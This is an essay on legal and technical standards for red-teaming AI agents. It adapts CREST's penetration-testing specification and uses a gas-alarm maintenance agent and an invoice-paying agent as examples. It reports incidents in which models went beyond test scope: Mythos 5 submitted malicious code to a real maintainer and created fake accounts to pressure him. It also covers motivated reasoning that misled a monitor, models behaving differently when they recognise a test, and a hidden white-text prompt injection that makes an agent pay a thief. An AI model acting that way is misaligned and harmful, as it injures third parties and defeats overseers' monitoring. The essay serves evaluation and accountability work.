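A standard that supports a rebuttable presumption must also specify which dangers testers have to look for, including dangers to people outside the contract. CREST lets the buyer and provider choose the scope, which would not be enough because the developer and landlord could leave out the alarms and still claim the presumption. The standard should also specify when a change to the model or its uses requires a new test. Otherwise a developer could rely on a report about a version it had since replaced.

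An *affirmative defence* can defeat a claim even when the claimant has proved carelessness, so the standard for using it must cover everything a careful developer would do about the risk, including repairing faults, instructing customers, monitoring the system after release and responding to incidents. Ohio's cybersecurity law requires a whole programme for this reason, and a red-teaming standard could be only one part of an AI equivalent. The law should also make an exception for known threats, as Utah's does, so that a developer who releases an agent with a fault its testers had described cannot escape liability by proving that the test was good.

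For *immunity*, the standard would have to define how safe the system must be, for example by setting a maximum rate at which an agent may wrongly close gas alarms and specifying a reliable way to measure it. CREST's specification covers only how to conduct a test. The legislature would also have to find another way to pay for the guest's care, such as compulsory insurance or a fund financed by developers.

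## What a red-team result does and does not show

A red-team report helps show due care only if the testing gave reliable information about the risk that later materialised. In the carbon monoxide case, the developer might produce a report showing that testers gave the maintenance agent thousands of gas alarms and never saw it wrongly close one. Its lawyers would ask the jury to infer that the risk was low, or at least looked low before release.

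Finding few failures in a red-team test is evidence that the risk is low only if the testers would probably have found more had the risk been high. They may have found few because they ran too few trials, tried the wrong situations or miscounted the failures, or because the agent recognised the test and behaved better. Even a sound result may no longer apply after the developer updates the agent.

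### Sampling

If an agent fails with probability p on each of 3,000 independent trials, the chance that the testers see no failures at all is

(1 − p)^3,000.

If the failure rate is 0.1%, testers have about a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 trials. A clean result therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.1% on the failure rate. (The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials.) The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but a rate of 0.1% would mean about 10,000 failures in 10 million similar alarms. Lowering the bound to one failure in a million would take about 3 million clean trials.

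Small failure rates also matter when someone can keep trying. If each attempt to misuse a system has a 0.5% chance of working, the developer could truthfully report that the system resisted 99.5% of attacks, but a person who makes 200 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.995^200).

Both calculations assume that every trial has the same chance of failure and that the trials do not affect one another. Real attackers learn from their failures, so 63% may be much too low. It can also be too high. An average success rate of 0.5% might mean that every harmful request works 0.5% of the time, or that one request in 200 always works and the others never do. Someone who picks a request at random and repeats it 200 times has a 63% chance of success in the first case and a 0.5% chance in the second. But in the second case, anyone who learns which request works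 can succeed every time.

The bound of 0.1% is equally unreliable if real use differs from the test. For example, the maintenance agent might wrongly close gas alarms only while clearing a backlog, and then 2% of the time. If 30 of the 3,000 test alarms arrived in a backlog, the testers would have had a 55% chance of seeing no failures. If a fifth of real alarms arrive in backlogs, the agent would wrongly close about 40,000 of every 10 million alarms, four times the supposed maximum. The testers could have avoided this mistake more easily by including more backlogs than by running more trials of the same kind.

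A search through records can miss failures for a similar reason. In July 2026, the AI developer Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems in three incidents during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar or worse severity.

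All four incidents occurred in tests built by the same outside partner, where a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. In most of the other transcripts, the model had no comparable opportunity, so those transcripts are little evidence of what it would do with one. Reporting the result as a failure rate of four in 481 million would therefore be a mistake.

### What attack success rates measure

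Red-teamers often summarise their results as an attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that produce the harmful behaviour. A developer with a rate of 2% may want to tell the jury that its competitor's rate is 6%. The comparison helps the developer only if both rates measure the same thing, and that thing is safety. Social scientists call the extent to which a test measures the abstract quality it is supposed to measure its *construct validity*. A spelling test, for example, is a poor measure of intelligence even when it is marked without error.

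In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates do not support the conclusions drawn from them. For a comparison to be meaningful, they say, the underlying quantities must be comparable and the measured rates must validly measure them.

One study they re-examined, by Huang and colleagues, violates the first condition. It reported that a new attack succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and an older one on only 31%. But for each request, the researchers collected 392 responses with the new attack and used the most promising one, while they collected only one response with the older attack. With 392 independent tries, an attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

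Chouldechova and colleagues also measured how often a model complies when a request is simply repeated, without a more sophisticated attack. They took 160 requests from another study, in which a version of Llama 2 had complied with 31% on a single try. When they had the model answer each request 50 times, with settings that made its answers vary widely, at least one answer was judged a success for 83% of the requests. The best attack in the original study had reached 88%, though the two studies judged success differently.

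The choice of requests can also make a rate invalid. The same 160 requests were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies, but one was merely a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly harmless. A model that answers harmless requests will look dangerous on such a test.

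Somebody, or more often another AI model, must then judge whether each response was harmful. If the true success rate is α, the judge catches a share T of the harmful responses, and it wrongly flags a share F of the harmless ones, the measured rate will on average be

T × α + F × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each respond harmfully 50% of the time, with a judge that classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. The judge catches 90% of the first system's harmful responses and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, which gives a measured rate of 60%. For the second system, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, which gives 46%. The first system appears more dangerous only because the judge makes different mistakes about it. Researchers have seen such differences in practice. Two automated judges frequently mistook a safe way that Claude 2.1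 responded for harmful behaviour.

A judge that misses failures also weakens a clean result. If it catches only 70% of wrongly closed alarms, the upper bound on the failure rate after 3,000 clean trials rises from 0.1% to about 0.14%, or 14,000 failures in 10 million alarms. The correction is small here, but it would be much larger if the judge missed the kind of failure that hurt the guest.

These criticisms apply to rates, and Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red-teaming that only looks for examples of bad behaviour. A tester who saves a log of the agent closing a genuine gas alarm has shown that it can happen. Rates are still useful to a developer comparing its own agent before and after a repair, as long as it tests both versions in the same situations with the same number of tries and checks the judge's accuracy on both.

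### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, was testing how well Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could carry out cyberattacks. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The evaluators had deliberately left internet access on and switched off Anthropic's cyber safeguards. On 28 July, AISI's security team detected unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

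Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the test's intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most severe case, the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. AISI set out to measure skill, but a report that gave only the model's score would have left out the most important finding.

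In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then replayed the worst run in a simulation. They restarted the model just before it submitted the code, using a summary of its earlier work. They added to this summary up to 16 indications that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. Even with all 16, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section with instructions not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

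They also asked the model directly about the situation. When the summary had about four additions, the model usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. Six of the seven models compared often continued the attack in circumstances where they gave similar answers. This gap between answers and actions depended partly on the wording of the question, since only three models showed it clearly when asked simply whether the maintainer was real.

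Any red-team report that relies on questions and answers has a serious weakness, because an agent's answers may not match what it does on the job. A maintenance agent might tell a tester that it must never close a gas alarm without sending an engineer and then, halfway through a long backlog, close one without sending anyone. Testers have to watch the agent do the job to catch this kind of failure.

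Mythos 5 often justified its attacks with bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated the maintainer's use of AI coding tools as evidence, although many real programmers use them. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers found supported this conclusion, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think it came from a drive to complete the task, though they lacked access to the training details that could confirm this.

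Such reasoning can also mislead automated judges. In one of Anthropic's incidents, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's written reasoning made its actions seem justified. A testing firm that relied on a similar monitor could record a failure as a pass.

### A larger test of eight models

Järviniemi and colleagues also checked whether the July attack was an isolated case by building 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and running each model several times on each one. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. The Mythos and Opus models come from Anthropic and the GPT models from OpenAI.

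| Model | Runs | Attempted delivery | What affects the interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Rarely considered that this might be a test of its conduct |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Stated in 89% of runs that the results from its tools were fabricated |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Ran out of room for text in 153 runs, so the rate might have been higher |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Stated in 24% of runs that the results from its tools were fabricated |
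| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Mostly held back because an attack was out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Much more aware of the test than Mythos 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Much more aware of the test than Mythos 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Mostly held back because of practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but their written reasoning differed. When GPT-5.5 did not attack, its reasoning was mainly about practical obstacles, so it might attack if a real situation made that easier. Opus 5.5's reasoning was mainly that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, which is better evidence of good conduct. A developer that reported only the two zeros would hide this difference from the jury.

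This test has the same sampling problem. Opus 5.5's 300 clean runs give an upper bound of about 1% if they are independent, but they came from 100 challenges run three times each. If the model always behaves the same way when it repeats a challenge, there are only 100 independent trials, and the bound is about 3%. Neither figure applies outside cybersecurity challenges like these, so the test gives almost no information about how the same models would handle a gas alarm.

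### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave worse in a test than in real use if it detects that its surroundings are simulated, because its actions then seem to hurt nobody, but it may behave better if it detects that testers are checking its conduct.

Järviniemi and colleagues looked for both in the models' written reasoning. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test of its conduct, although it identified this purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards. The later Anthropic models recognised the test far more often, so the researchers could not confidently attribute the fall from 60% to almost zero to better behaviour rather than better recognition of tests.

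In the worst case, a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, so those runs provide no evidence about real use. If it recognises 270 of 300 clean runs as tests, only 30 informative runs remain, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1% to 9.5%. Testers cannot make this correction accurately, because a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its assessment in its *Risk Report* (2026) that such awareness may be more common than it believes.

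Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model says that it is in a simulation. A developer might object that its model misbehaved only because it knew nothing was real. This could be partly true of GPT-6 Astra, and the researchers accept that its awareness complicates the result. But a model can evidently mistake real use for a simulation too. In the July incident, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated and attacked them, and OpenAI has detected awareness of this kind in 0.76% of its internal real-world traffic.

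The maintenance agent may have no reason to treat a gas alarm as a test of its conduct, particularly if the testers replay alerts recorded in real buildings. But it could easily recognise a test set in an invented building with three tenants and a carbon monoxide leak every ten minutes. The guest's lawyers could ask the testers how they made the alarms realistic and whether they had read the agent's reasoning for signs that it recognised the test.

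### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

An outside expert can agree that a system's risk is low and still think the developer has not shown that it is. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, took this view in October 2026 when it reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by acting against their developers' intentions.

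Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with that conclusion as their best guess, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk, which a developer must assume when it argues from a clean result.

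Jurkovic and colleagues describe METR's review as "relatively lightweight" and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. The internal version included examples missing from the public one, which led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

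A second review, of a different section, had a similar outcome. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

A developer's lawyer could accurately quote either review as independent confirmation that the risk was low. But the quotation would leave out the reasons for that conclusion, which determine how long it remains valid. If a model is safe mainly because it lacks the skill to do serious damage, a more capable successor may not be safe.

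### Expiry

A red-team result describes one version of a system, with the tools and safeguards it had during the test. In the test of eight models, the rate of attempted attacks fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), an earlier AISI report, also found that GPT-6 Astra took such actions more often than the two older models. A company that tested its agent on GPT-5.5 and then switched to GPT-6 Astra could not rely on the old result, even if it had changed nothing else.

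A red-team result depends on the safeguards in place during the test as much as on the version tested. AISI tested Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic deploys with its generally available models, so a claimant could not use the 60% figure as the failure rate of a product that has them. A developer whose testers left the safeguards on would learn little about what happens if a customer turns them off or an attacker gets around them. Some safeguards may also fail when users modify a model. In October 2026 AISI reported that filtering the training data of openly available protein models was effective, but that the protection might not last if somebody trained the model further.

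The maintenance agent could change without any update from its developer. A landlord might connect it to a new alarm system that labels gas warnings differently, or let it close alerts when before it could only sort them. Testers who had watched the agent sort alerts correctly would not have seen it make the mistake that injured the guest.

An old red-team report remains relevant to what the developer knew when it released the tested version. If that version injured someone, the jury can consider the report even years later. If a later version caused the injury, the developer would have to explain why it thought the old result still applied, for example because it had changed only the colour of a menu.

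### The strongest statement a report can support

If the testers saw the agent close a genuine gas alarm, they can say so and give the date, the version and a log. If they found no failures, they need to word the result more carefully. The statement should identify the version, tools and safeguards, and describe the situations the testers tried and how much effort they made. Four people finding nothing in a month is stronger evidence than two people finding nothing in an afternoon. The statement should also give the assumptions behind the upper bound, including that the agent did not recognise the test and behave differently as a result.

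If the testers drew the alarms independently from a realistic range of situations and checked every outcome by hand, the developer of the maintenance agent could defend a statement like this one:

> "Between 2 and 27 March, four testers spent 320 hours on version 2.3 of the agent, with its release tools and safeguards on. The agent wrongly closed none of 3,000 simulated gas alarms, a third of them in backlogs. This gives a 95% upper bound of about 0.1% on its failure rate for similar alarms, assuming it behaves the same way outside a test."

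## Rewriting the specification for AI systems

A developer could publish a statement like that one today, but CREST's specification would not require it. CREST wrote the specification for tests of ordinary software. Its record-keeping rules would suit AI red-teaming with small changes, but its rules on scope and severity would need larger ones, and it has no rule on how long a result stays valid. The table gives one way to adapt each clause.

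| CREST's clause | Decision | Version for AI red-teaming |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer defines its goals | Keep | No goal may promise that something cannot happen |
| The provider explains the full attack surface | Extend | Cover the agent's tools, memory and data, and everyone its actions could hurt |
| Buyer and provider agree the scope | Replace | Testers list the foreseeable harms, then test each one or give a reason for leaving it out |
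| No minimum effort | Add | Minimum hours and a stopping rule for each serious harm |
| The report lists exclusions, restrictions and departures from the plan | Keep | Explain how each one affects the conclusions |
| A timeline of the main activities, with logs on request | Keep | Store every input, output and action, with the version and settings |
| Enough detail to reproduce each problem | Keep | Give the number of tries and the number of failures |
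| A CVSS severity rating for each vulnerability | Replace | Rate the harm to people |
| Advice on fixing each vulnerability | Keep | Where no repair exists, advise on limiting what the agent may do |
| A "statement of totality" | Keep and define | One line for every listed harm |
| A signed attestation | Keep | Name the version, and the changes that end the attestation's validity |
| One test with one date | Replace | Events that trigger a new test |

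### Records that carry over

CREST wants the provider to repeat the buyer's goals in every scoping document and report. An AI version should keep this practice, because testers looking for ways to hijack an agent will run different trials from testers checking whether it does its ordinary job safely. But it should exclude goals that no test can achieve, such as CREST's example of positive assurance against unauthorised disclosure. The developer of the maintenance agent could instead aim to estimate how often the agent closes a genuine gas alarm.

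AI red-teaming needs more detailed logs than a penetration test. A small change in wording or settings can change a language model's answer, so a red-teamer has to keep the full text of each exchange and every action the agent took. Many red-teamers also use other AI models to write and send their attacks. CREST has studied a similar use of AI in threat-led penetration testing, which imitates the attackers most likely to target a client. According to *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026), providers that use AI need to record automated actions, interventions by human testers, and decisions that affect the engagement. With such records, an expert for either side could check whether a person ever looked at the worst results.

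CREST's research also recommends documenting changes to the test conditions and considering how they affect the conclusions. In a threat-led test, waiting for a human to approve each step can slow the simulated attack and distort the results on how well the client responds. A red-teamer has a similar problem if the developer allows only 50 messages an hour. The 2023 specification already requires the provider to record such a limit. An AI version should also require the provider to explain how the limit affected the test, for example that the testers had no time for attacks that build up over a long conversation.

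Faults in AI systems are harder to reproduce than faults in ordinary software. If an agent closes a certain gas alarm in three runs out of ten, a client who tries it once has a 70% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and may conclude in good faith that the testers made a mistake. The testers can prevent this by reporting how many times they ran the test and how many of those runs failed.

### Scope, effort, severity and expiry

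Under CREST's specification, the developer and landlord could agree to leave out gas alarms. An AI standard could instead require the testers to list harms based on what the agent can do. For each action, they would ask who could be hurt if the agent acted wrongly, failed to act, or obeyed the wrong person. The maintenance agent can close alerts, so its testers would within minutes identify gas alarms and the residents and visitors who depend on them. The landlord could add harms to the list but could not negotiate to remove any.

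A firm given only a list of harms could spend ten minutes on each. For any harm that could kill, injure or ruin someone, the standard might require at least 40 hours of searching, and then more until 20 hours had passed without a new kind of failure. The minimum is needed because the stopping rule alone would let poor testers finish early when they found nothing. These numbers are illustrative, and a standards body would have to set the actual ones from experience.

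Searching for failures and measuring how often they occur should be separate stages. Testers who keep running trials until the results look good will understate the failure rate. They should fix the number of trials before they start measuring, then report all of them, with the uncertainty in the estimated rate.

CVSS rates a software flaw from 0 to 10 based on how an attacker would reach it, how difficult the attack is, and how the attack affects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of systems and data. Version 4.0 lets users factor in danger to human safety, but the method still assumes that somebody exploits the flaw. Nobody attacked the maintenance agent, which had permission to close alerts and closed the wrong one. A scale for AI systems could use the worst realistic injury or loss, the number of people exposed, whether anyone can undo the damage, and how often the failure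 would occur in normal use.

Since a red-team result describes only one version of a system, the standard should require a new test when the developer:

- changes the model, its instructions or its safeguards;
- gives the agent a new tool or permission;
- sells it for a new use;
- learns of an accident or a published attack that involves a listed harm.

Testers would need to repeat only the trials that the change could affect and explain in writing why the other results still hold. A calendar deadline would also be useful, because attackers improve even if the agent stays the same.

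### CREST's AI standards of 2026

CREST began accrediting AI work in July 2026. Simpson's (2026) announcement for CREST describes two additions to its accreditation standards. Domain 7 covers how a testing firm governs its own use of AI, and Annex B covers firms that use AI within penetration tests. More than 50 members had already started the process at launch. None held the Annex B accreditation then, but Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* reports that ten firms received it within weeks. Both additions treat AI as the tester's tool, so a firm could satisfy them without ever having tested an AI system.

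In August, CREST launched Security Testing of AI, an accreditation that covers a firm's ability to test such systems. Tarre (2026) reports in *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* that CREST assesses a firm's expertise, methods, quality controls and tools, and the evidence behind its conclusions. Firms must already hold CREST's penetration testing accreditation or apply for it at the same time. The standard covers the whole system around a model, including its instructions, memory, data sources and tools, and the downstream systems its outputs affect. Testers of the maintenance agent would therefore have to consider the building's alarm system as well as the language model.

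CREST's public descriptions of its Security Testing of AI standard deal with the testing firm throughout. They do not mention a "defensible" test of an AI system, a minimum scope or a required form of sign-off. The full text, which CREST emails to anyone who completes a short form, may go further, but CREST appears to accredit testing firms and leave the design of each test to them and their clients.

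It also appears to cover only security. IoT Insider reports that CREST assesses how firms identify and evaluate "AI-specific security risks". The examples in Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers* are prompt injection (hiding commands in text that the model reads), manipulation of the documents it retrieves, and weaknesses in the software that coordinates its work. All of these involve an intruder. A firm accredited to look for them might test the maintenance agent thoroughly for all three and never check whether the agent closes a gas alarm by mistake.

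CREST can now accredit organisations to test AI systems, but it has apparently not published the specification that a defensible test would also need. It could publish an AI edition of the 2023 document and let only firms with the August accreditation use it. CREST has listed further AI requirements as coming soon, but these cover the use of AI in services such as incident response and threat intelligence.

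### Other sources for the missing content

The list of harms should start from a document that the developer did not write. NIST's 2024 generative AI profile of its AI Risk Management Framework lists twelve risks, including dangerous content, confident falsehoods and loss of privacy. The profile is finished and free, so a standards body could adopt it as a starting list now. But its categories are too broad to direct a tester to a case as specific as a gas alarm, and the actions it suggests are voluntary. NIST's draft guidance of January 2026 covers automated benchmark evaluations of language models, which are a different kind of test, but its advice on reporting could be useful.

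The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) gives better guidance on turning a category into a test. Testers first write risk scenarios, then turn them into attack scenarios. They base the scope on a set of safety concerns as well as on the information an attacker might want to steal. The institute also supplies sample documents for each stage, which would help firms produce reports that a court could compare.

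OWASP, whose verification standards CREST already uses for web and mobile applications, offers the most detailed candidate for specifying the attacks. Its *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) was an introduction to the subject, and its *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* page now also lists a fuller manual with eight phases. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, says the phases run from planning to repair. The scoring methods include pass@k, which here would measure how often at least one of *k* tries succeeds. Testers also add each successful attack to the developer's automatic checks, which repeat it on later versions. This retesting takes little effort, but a new version can resist every old attack and still be vulnerable to a new one.

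The manual was open for public comment in July 2026, so a standard that adopted it then would have relied on text that might change. NeuralTrust is not a neutral judge of it, because the manual's appendix features one of the company's attacks.

AIUC-1, a certification scheme that the startup Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched in 2025, could supply a timetable. Under one of its controls, reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, outside experts test a system for false statements at least every three months. They base the scope on a list of risk types, and the developer keeps records of their qualifications and independence. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* describes a control that requires testing at the same interval for tool calls, the commands an agent sends to other software. Testers check for unauthorised actions, access to restricted information,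 and decisions beyond the agent's intended scope. This control would suit an agent that makes payments better than it suits the maintenance agent, whose job was to close alerts.

AIUC-1 covers safety as well as security, as the Cloud Security Alliance points out, and companies can already buy the certificate. But its quarterly timetable would leave a gap of up to three months after a risky update, so it should supplement the triggers for retesting rather than replace them.

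An international standard would probably carry more authority in court than a vendor's scheme. ISO/IEC 42119-7, the specification for AI red-teaming, is still at an early stage. The Institute for Standardization of Serbia lists it at stage 20.00, meaning the committee has registered the project, and describes its planned content as "guidance". The standard is due to cover how to document findings and fit red-teaming into a system's life cycle. If the final text contains only recommendations, a developer could follow it but would find it hard to prove compliance.

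ISO/IEC (2025) has published part 2 of the series, an overview of AI testing that builds on existing software standards. Part 8 is at the same stage as the red-teaming specification, although ISO/IEC reports that a working group has prepared a draft. The plan for part 8 includes requirements as well as guidance and treats safety as part of quality. Singapore proposed it, and delegates from more than 35 national bodies were due to attend the April 2026 meeting that considered it, according to IDM's *Singapore pushes global GenAI testing benchmark* (2026). But part 8 covers systems that take text and return text, and an agent that pays bills or closes alarms does more than that.

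No single one of these documents could replace the specification. A workable draft might take its starting list from NIST, its scenarios from Japan, its attacks from OWASP and its schedule from AIUC-1, and keep CREST's rules on records. The rules for excluding a harm would still have to be written from scratch.

### A worked example: email and payments

In this invented example, a company sells an agent that runs the accounts inbox of small businesses. The agent reads and answers suppliers' emails, matches invoices to orders, and pays up to £20,000 without human approval. Before releasing version 1.4, the company hires testers who follow the adapted specification.

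The testers start from what the agent can do, which is read, write and pay, and list six harms.

| Foreseeable harm | Who could be hurt | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An email tricks the agent into paying a thief | The customer | 60 attack emails, ten tries each | One email worked in nine of ten tries |
| The agent pays an invoice twice | The customer | 400 invoices, each followed by a reminder | Paid six of them twice |
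| It sends personal data to the wrong person | The customer's staff and suppliers | 300 requests for information | No failures |
| It files away an urgent warning, such as a product recall | The customer's workers and the public | 300 warnings among ordinary emails | No failures |
| It falsely accuses a supplier of fraud | Suppliers | 300 disputed invoices | No failures |
| It pays a foreign account under sanctions | The customer, which could be fined | None | Excluded |

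The testers found no successful email attack until hour 31, when one of them hid a command in an invoice as white text on a white background. The agent followed the command and paid the wrong account. The stopping rule required another 20 hours of searching after that discovery, so the testers continued to hour 51 instead of finishing at hour 40. They then wrote the 60 attack emails, using every method they had tried, and ran the counted trials.

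Nine successes in ten tries are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%, and even 55% would be enough for a thief. The testers give no upper bound for email attacks in general, because real thieves do not pick at random from a tester's list. They can give one for double payments, because nobody is trying to cause them. The agent failed 1.5% of the time, with a 95% upper bound of about 3%. For each of the three harms with 300 trials and no failures, the upper bound is about 1%. These bounds apply only to emails and invoices like those in the test.

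The testers rate the hidden command as severe because any stranger could send one and the customer could lose £20,000 per email with little hope of recovering it. They rate the double payments as minor because a customer that receives 200 reminders a year would make about three double payments, and suppliers usually return the money. The testers could have scored the hidden command with CVSS, but a double payment would be hard to score because it involves no attacker.

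The report records the exclusion like this:

> "We excluded payments abroad from the test. Version 1.4 cannot make them, and the bank connection rejected all 20 that we tried to force. This exclusion ends if the developer enables such payments."

The senior tester then signs one sentence:

> "Between 4 and 29 May, we tested version 1.4 for five of the six harms listed, with its release tools and safeguards on. One email attack made it pay a thief in 9 of 10 tries, and it paid 6 of 400 invoices twice. We found no failures for the other three harms. We did not test payments abroad, and this statement does not cover later versions."

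The sentence is long and would make poor advertising, but a judge could learn from it what the testers found and what they left out.

The developer responds by stripping hidden text from attachments, which creates version 1.5. The testers write new attack emails for the retest, because a repair may block only the attack that prompted it. They also repeat the 400 reminders, since the repair changes how the agent reads invoices. They can keep the results of the safety-warning trials if the warnings arrived as plain emails without attachments and the new report gives this reason.

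### Complying on paper

The developer of the maintenance agent might try to satisfy the adapted specification without testing gas alarms. The simplest way is to list the harm and exclude it, saying the landlord's engineers are responsible for alarms. If the standard accepted any written reason, the exclusion would comply, and the guest would be hardly better off than under CREST's current text.

The standard therefore has to limit the acceptable reasons for excluding a harm from the test. It could accept an exclusion if the agent cannot cause the harm and the testers have checked this, as with the payments abroad, or if another current test of the same version covers it. It could also accept one if testing would cost more than the harm it might prevent, provided that the report gives the figures and the harm could not kill or seriously injure anyone. A developer with none of these reasons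 would have to test for the harm, disable the function that could cause it, or stop claiming to meet the standard. In the guest's case, stopping the agent from closing gas alarms would have been simple and would have kept most of its usefulness.

The developer might next merge gas alarms into a broad entry called "errors in handling alerts" and test that entry with 3,000 reports of dripping taps. Requiring a separate line and separate trials for every potentially fatal harm would prevent this. The developer might instead leave gas alarms off the list. But the testers are supposed to derive the list from the agent's powers, and closing an alert is the most obvious of these, so the guest's lawyers could use the document itself to show that the developer had not complied. This would be much harder to show under CREST's specification, which has no list.

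The hardest evasion to prevent is a test that covers the right harm in easy conditions. The developer could test the agent on thousands of gas alarms one at a time, but never during a backlog like the one in which it made its mistake. The standard can require conditions drawn from records of real use, including the busiest days, but a new product has no such records, and no document can name every condition in advance. Where the standard doesn't specify the conditions, the court has to rely on the testers' judgement and on cross-examination.

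Even so, under the adapted text the developer would have to disguise a gap in the testing, whereas CREST's specification lets it agree to a narrow scope and comply honestly. A jury could see from the logs what the developer had done.

### Fixed or flexible scope

A standard with a fixed scope would specify the harms, the trials and perhaps the exact prompts. Buyers and courts could then compare two developers directly, and neither developer could leave out an inconvenient harm. But developers would know the tests in advance and could train their models to pass them. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* reports that many buyers already struggle to tell whether a vendor can test how a system really behaves or only runs a packaged set of jailbreak prompts (messages written to get past a model's safeguards). Under a fully fixed standard, running a packaged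 set would be enough to comply.

Fixed lists also don't suit every product. A company that sells an agent for booking squash courts should not have to pay experts to test whether it helps with biological weapons. CREST left scope open for much the same reason. An open scope lets good testers follow unexpected leads, but it also means a weak test can comply as easily as a thorough one.

A standards body should specify the parts of a test that a developer has a motive to weaken, including the list of harms, the acceptable reasons for exclusions, the minimum effort and the form of the report. Testers should remain free to choose their methods, since an attack that works this year may be useless next year. Under these rules, the squash company could exclude biological weapons with little work if its agent can discuss only bookings and the testers have confirmed this. If the agent runs on a general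 chatbot that will talk about anything, the harm is still possible and the exclusion should be rejected.

Additional modules could cover particular powers, such as spending money, controlling safety equipment or giving medical advice. CREST already does something similar for web and mobile applications. A module on safety equipment would list gas alarms, so the developer would find it hard to claim that nobody had thought of them. The standards body could also publish the harms but keep some of the trials secret and replace them every year, to stop developers from training on them. It would have to release the old trials to both sides in a lawsuit so that the guest's experts could check whether the test was any good.

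This compromise would be expensive for small developers. At 40 hours each, searching for six serious harms would take 240 hours before the counted trials began, and would cost £36,000 at an assumed £150 an hour. A large company could easily afford this, but a firm of three people might have to delay its product or remove some of the agent's powers. Removing a power may be the better result if it lets the agent silence a gas alarm. But the minimum should be close to zero for an agent that might book the wrong squash court, so the hours have to depend on the severity of the harm, not the number of harms listed.

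## Who tests, and who answers for the test

A court would want to know whether the testers had the skill to find the danger (competence), whether they were free to report it (independence), and whether anyone could hold them responsible for careless work (accountability). Forty hours of searching are worth little if the testers cannot recognise a dangerous answer, or would lose their best client by reporting one. Testers often have one of these qualities without another. A retired judge would be independent but would lack the skill to find hidden commands, while the developer's own engineers may understand the agent better than anyone but still hope for a clean result.

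CREST addresses competence through examinations and accreditation, and accountability through its code of conduct and complaints process. It relies for independence mostly on the tester being a separate company, although the client chooses and pays that company.

### Competence

AI red-teaming has no general equivalent of CREST's list of accepted examinations, and a single list would be hard to write. A biologist is needed to judge whether a model's instructions for growing a virus would work, and a clinician to judge whether a chatbot's reply to a suicidal teenager made things worse. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* describes separate outside assessments of GPT-5 for risks including deception, cyberattacks and the planning of laboratory work. CREST's new accreditation for AI testing appears to cover only the security part of this work.

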